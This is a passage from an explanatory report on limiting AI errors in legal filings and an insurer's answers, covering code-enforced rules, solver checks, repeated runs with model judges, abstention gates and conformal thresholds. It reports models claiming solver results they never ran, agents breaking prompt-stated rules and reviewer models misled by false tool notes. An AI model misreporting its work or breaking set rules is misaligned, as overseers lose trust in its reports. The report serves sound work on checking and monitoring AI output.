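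In the same ruling, Elrod observes that AI errors are now often false quotations or false statements of law attributed to real cases, which are harder to recognise than invented cases. This suggests that the count could fall faster than the number of errors. The brief in *Fletcher* contained 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements. It cited one decision as reversing a penalty against a lawyer, when that decision had upheld the penalty. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* explains that a citation of this kind can pass both a search for the case and a quick skim, because the case exists and deals with a related subject.

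In the example of 100 errors, when better search removed 60 obvious errors, the number that reviewers caught fell by 71 percent, from 76 to 22, while the number they missed fell by 25 percent, from 24 to 18. If opponents and judges are the reviewers and the database records what they catch, recorded cases could fall steeply while undetected ones fall much less. These percentages are invented and don't measure the real size of the effect. To measure it, researchers would have to draw briefs at random, including ones that nobody had challenged, and read every decision cited in them.

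In court, the opposing side has a reason to look for errors. In a Florida employment case, the employer's lawyers told the appeals court about two non-existent opinions and at least five non-existent quotations, according to Human Resources Director's *Lawyer's fake citations draw sanctions in retaliation appeal* (2026). The insurer's customers, by contrast, may have no lawyer and may not know which edition of the policy applies.

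## Stronger checks and the assumptions they rest on

Few customers will find the errors themselves, so the insurer has reason to add checks that do not depend on a reviewer's attention. Some of these checks can justify a stated limit on errors, but the limit covers only part of an answer and holds only under certain assumptions.

### What ordinary software can settle

A conventional program can compare an answer with the insurer's records and block it if they don't match. If the program and the records are correct, no error of that kind gets through, which meets the strict guarantee, R = 0, for one property of the answer.

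| Check | What it settles | What it leaves to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the cited clause | Clause 14 exists in the 2026 edition | Whether clause 14 answers the question |
| Search the clause for the quoted words | "More than 30 days in a row" appears there | Whether another clause makes an exception |
| Count the days from 1 April to 16 May | There are 45, which is more than 30 | Whether the house was empty, in the policy's sense, on all of them |
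| Compare the edition with the customer's start date | The 2026 edition applies | Whether the date on file is right |
| Hold every refusal letter until a specialist approves it | No letter goes out without approval | Whether the specialist read it |

Comparing the edition with the start date would have stopped the reply based on the 2024 clause, which got past everything else. The other checks miss errors more easily. A search for quoted words cannot test paraphrases, such as those in Rollo's corrected brief. A calculation can be done correctly on wrong inputs. If a model reads the dates from the handler's message and misreads 16 May as 16 April, the program correctly counts 15 days, but the answer is still wrong.

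Software can also control what an agent does. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, compared rules written in a prompt with the same rules enforced by code. They examined 126 requirements for three test agents: an airline service desk, a voice assistant in a car and an assistant for medical records. They judged that code could enforce 93 of the requirements (74 percent), nearly all with simple checks. For example, before the airline agent cancels a ticket, a program can confirm that the ticket belongs to the customer who asked.

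When the rules were only in the prompt, agents broke at least one enforceable rule in 20 to 78 percent of tasks. The highest figure comes from medical tasks designed to provoke a breach, with rules written by a language model. On the airline tasks, using a stronger model cut the rate from 52 to 20 percent. Enforcing the rules in code cut it to zero, because the program rejects any call that breaks a rule. With this enforcement, agents also completed at least as many tasks as before. GPT-5's success rate on the car tasks rose from 59 to 72 percent, perhaps because the error message showed what to change. Some of the other gains were small enough to be due to chance.

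Code could not enforce some of the airline's rules, including the one against giving information that neither the customer nor the tools had supplied. Although a program can block an unauthorised refund, it cannot recognise every invented statement about refunds.

### Checking an answer against encoded rules

A program can check more of an answer if somebody first turns the policy into logic. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a service that does this and names insurance eligibility as one use in AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* For burst pipes, the insurer's rules might be:

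- If the edition is 2026, the policy covers the damage exactly when the home was empty for 30 days or less.
- If the edition is 2024, the policy covers the damage exactly when the home was empty for 60 days or less.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes two steps for each answer. First, language models translate the question and answer into values for the variables in the rules, such as "days empty = 45" and "covered = true". Then a solver, a program that works out whether logical statements can all be true together, compares these values with the rules. If the edition is 2026, the solver finds that the answer contradicts the rules. If nobody has mentioned the edition, it finds that the answer could be true or false and produces a scenario for each possibility. This would show the claims handler which fact is missing.

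But the service can also take conditions from the answer. If the assistant writes that the 2024 edition covers the damage, the translation may set the edition to 2024, and the solver will correctly find the answer valid. To catch a wrong edition, the insurer would have to supply the edition from the customer's file.

The solver's result is mathematically sound if the translation is correct, but AWS warns that the translation may contain errors. Several models therefore translate each text separately, and the share that agree becomes a confidence score. The customer sets the minimum score, and a higher minimum lets through fewer wrong translations but causes the service to report more answers as ambiguous.

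A valid result also covers only what the variables express. In AWS's example, a student claims that a forged doctor's note allows late homework. That claim might pass if no variable records whether the note is genuine. The insurer's rules have no variable for a neighbour sleeping in the house for one night, which might restart the count of empty days.

In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) report that the service exceeded 99 percent soundness on their benchmarks and almost never judged an invalid statement valid. The result is very good, but it comes from the service's developers and may not carry over to a policy with vaguer terms.

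Translation has been much less reliable in less controlled settings. *Know Your Limits* (2026) tested models that turned legal texts into programs for a solver. The translations often introduced wrong assumptions, and even the best model, Claude, wrote faulty code in about a quarter of cases. Some models also reported a definite result without running the code, when the solver's actual result was neutral. An application should therefore run the solver itself rather than accept a model's report of the result.

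A solver can find some translation errors, such as two rules that contradict each other, but it cannot detect a wrong rule that is consistent with the others, such as one that gives the 2026 edition a 60-day limit. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), a survey of such translation, calls solver feedback "rigorous but partial" and describes checking the meaning as a different and harder problem.

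AWS has since automated some of the repair work. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026), one new procedure rewrites variable descriptions that cause ambiguity, and another changes a policy until it passes the customer's tests. The second procedure makes the tests more important, because if an insurance specialist wrote a test with the old limit, it could change a correct rule into a wrong one.

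### Repeated runs and a judge

Many answers don't reduce to a few variables. For these, a developer can run the model several times and have a second model, the judge, choose among the results. Rautenberg and Schippkus (2026), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs*, work out what this can achieve for a fixed question with a definite answer. If each run is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, the chance that all n runs are wrong is

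eⁿ

With e = 0.05 and three runs, this is 0.000125, or about one of the insurer's 10,000 weekly questions. But it is only the chance that no correct answer exists among the three. The judge still has to find a correct one. Let t be the chance that it accepts a correct answer and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If the software picks at random among the accepted answers, the chance that its choice is wrong is

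e·f / ((1 − e)·t + e·f)

For a judge with t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, this is 0.01 / 0.865, or 1.2 percent. The insurer would send out about 115 wrong answers a week and would have no accepted answer for about 25 questions. The formula doesn't include the number of runs. More runs make the judge more likely to accept an answer, but only a better model or a better judge can make the accepted answer more reliable.

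Rautenberg and Schippkus improve the judge by taking a majority vote of several judgments. If each vote accepts a wrong answer 25 percent of the time and the votes are independent, a majority of 17 accepts it only about 1.2 percent of the time. In their experiments, a small model had to find a particular word in a short text, and the results matched the formulas. However, the judge was a program that reversed the right verdict at random in a quarter of cases. Its errors were independent by design, so the experiments do not test whether a real judge's errors are independent.

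Both parts of the method fail when errors share a cause. Suppose 100 of the insurer's 500 weekly errors occur because the search returned only the 2024 clause, and the other 400 are random slips spread over the remaining 9,900 questions. On average, three runs will all be wrong on fewer than one of those 9,900 questions. On the other 100, the model receives the same clause each time and gives the same wrong answer. About 101 questions therefore have no correct answer to choose, compared with about one if all 500 errors were random. A judge with the same clause in its prompt will probably accept the wrong answer too, however many times it votes.

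### Models as reviewers

Different models might seem likely to make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. They had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, which is close to checking whether a passage supports a claim. Kohli measured the average correlation ρ between the models' errors and used a standard formula for the number of independent votes that k correlated votes are worth:

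k / (1 + (k − 1)·ρ)

On the main dataset, the correlation ρ was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time. The panel scored 72.0 percent, and its best member scored 71.8 percent.

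Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct label for each item and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared errors are open to dispute. But *SynthAVE* (2026) found a similar result in labelling products for online shops, where 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. In that study, the panel did outperform each individual judge. Errors were more strongly correlated within a model family (0.53) than between families (0.34), so the insurer would gain more from adding a judge from another supplier than from giving the same judge a new prompt.

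Judges can also be too lenient, as GPT-4o was when Harada and colleagues had it check compliance with lists of rules. A judge that receives the results of other checks may also trust them too much. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave eleven model configurations from four vendors code samples, some with a known security flaw and some with the flaw repaired. The samples came with false notes in the style of an analysis tool, some stating that a missing safety check was present and others that an existing check was missing.

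The false assurances lowered the share of flaws that the models found by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. The false alarms never significantly lowered accuracy. One model, deepseek-chat, disputed false alarms in 80 percent of its answers but false assurances in only 28 percent. An alarm seems to make the model look for the missing check, while an assurance seems to make it less likely to look. The model could usually identify false assurances when Liu and Gao asked it only to verify the notes, refuting 76 percent of them and 79 percent of the false alarms.

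Telling the models to treat assurances as unverified raised accuracy from 64 to 82 percent in one test, but only from 38 to 45 percent on new code, a gain that could be due to chance. Verifying each note in a separate request, then showing the model which notes the code contradicted, worked better. On new code, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy when given false assurances from 54 to 66 percent. A second model's accuracy rose from 78 to 84 percent, which could also be due to chance.

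The insurer's own software could create the same problem. If a program confirms that a quotation matches clause 14 and sends the note "citation verified" to a reviewing model, the model may treat the whole answer as checked. A note such as "the quoted words appear in clause 14 of the 2024 edition; nobody has checked whether this edition applies" would be safer, though Liu and Gao did not test notes that were accurate but covered only part of an answer.

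### An instruction to abstain, a gate, or both

An application can also avoid errors by answering fewer questions. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, compared an instruction to abstain when evidence is insufficient with a rule-based gate outside the model, and with both together. The gate uses three measures between 0 and 1. A is the share of three answers that agree, P is the similarity between the answers to the original question and a reworded one, and C is the share of the answer's main words that appear in the supplied text. The gate blocks an answer if

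1 − (A + P + C)/3 > 0.55

The test had 50 questions, ten of them answerable. The other 40 had missing or conflicting evidence, and some of these included pressure to answer anyway. The table gives the share of all 50 that received a hallucinated answer.

| | No safeguard | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |

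Hintsanen concludes that neither method is sufficient alone. For the two GPT-4o models, however, the instruction performed the same as the combination. Its only drawback was that each model refused one of the ten answerable questions, and adding the gate could not fix this because the combination abstains whenever either part does. The gate was more useful for the weakest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. In a second test, with 100 questions and no documents, that model abstained on 62 with the instruction alone and on all 100 with the gate added.

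The gate did worst when two sources conflicted, letting both GPT-4o models answer seven of ten such questions. Like repeated runs, the gate measures whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, and here the model picked one source and kept repeating its answer in words that appeared in the text. Even the lowest values that Hintsanen reports for these answers (0.67, 0.46 and 0.26) give a score of 0.54, just under the limit.

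The instruction's success should not be generalised too far, because by the 3/n rule, no failures on 40 questions is compatible with a true failure rate of about 7 percent. The model was also given both sources in the conflicting questions, whereas Setiawan's models were given one false passage and nothing to contradict it. Those models often answered despite a similar instruction, and the two-pass checks that stopped more of those answers also withheld many good ones.

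### Thresholds set on labelled answers

Hintsanen's threshold of 0.55 has no stated error rate. Conformal methods use labelled examples to choose a threshold with a stated error rate. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, applied a conformal method to an agent that searches Wikipedia up to three times before it answers.

Software first splits each answer into single claims and scores each claim by its similarity to the retrieved passages. For a set of calibration questions, somebody or something labels every claim as supported or unsupported. The software then notes the highest score that any unsupported claim received on each question. A threshold above that score would have removed every unsupported claim from that answer. With n calibration questions and a target of 1 − α, the software sorts these highest scores from low to high and takes the one in position

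k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 30 questions and a 95 percent target, k is 30, the highest of all. If a new question resembles the old ones, its own highest unsupported score is equally likely to take any of the 31 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it falls below the threshold is therefore 30/31, or about 97 percent. When it does, the filter removes every unsupported claim from the new answer.

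The target is the probability that everything left in an answer is supported. It is not the share of true claims within one answer, as Rehman and Yeh point out in an earlier paper, *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). An answer with nothing left also counts as a success. For GPT-6 Luna on questions that people had typed into a search engine, the results were:

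| | No filter | 80% target | 90% target | 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that still got an answer | 100% | 79.3% | 51.4% | 17.2% |
| Of those answers, fully supported | 65.3% | 78.1% | 84.5% | 89.1% |

At the strictest target, about 98 percent of responses met the standard, but most of them were empty. At these rates, the insurer's 10,000 questions would produce about 1,720 answers, of which about 190 would contain an unsupported claim. A promise that 95 percent of responses meet the standard would therefore hold only if the empty ones were counted. The trade-off was better on a set of trivia questions, where 51.2 percent of questions received answers and 95.6 percent of those answers were fully supported.

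Each dataset had only 60 questions, which the researchers repeatedly divided into calibration and test halves, so the figures are rough. The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the labels, which GPT-6 Luna assigned to its own claims. Even with perfect labels, a supported claim could be incorrect, as with the 60-day limit, which the 2024 clause supports. Removing claims can also mislead the claims handler, even when everything left is supported. For example, the filter could keep "the policy covers burst pipes" but delete the sentence about empty homes.

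A limit on errors among the answers that staff see would be more useful to the insurer. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a method that accepts or withholds whole answers. For each threshold, it measures the error rate among the labelled answers that the threshold would accept and calculates an upper limit that allows for chance. It then chooses the most permissive threshold whose limit meets the target.

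All these guarantees require exchangeability, meaning roughly that the new questions and answers could have been drawn from the same pool as the calibration set. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when this assumption fails. When the calibration claims were written by GPT-4 and the test claims by another model, the share of fully factual responses could fall below the target, most clearly on mathematics problems. The share also fell sharply when some of the true claims in the test answers were replaced with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data restored the target but left many more answers empty.

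The search step can break the assumption as well. In *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026) used a conformal threshold to discard retrieved passages that probably came from the wrong source. This improved answers by up to 6 percent on some datasets, but they state that the guarantee does not hold in general, because exchangeability depends on how the search is set up. A new policy edition can also break the assumption, and the threshold will keep accepting and withholding answers with no sign that the stated limit no longer holds.
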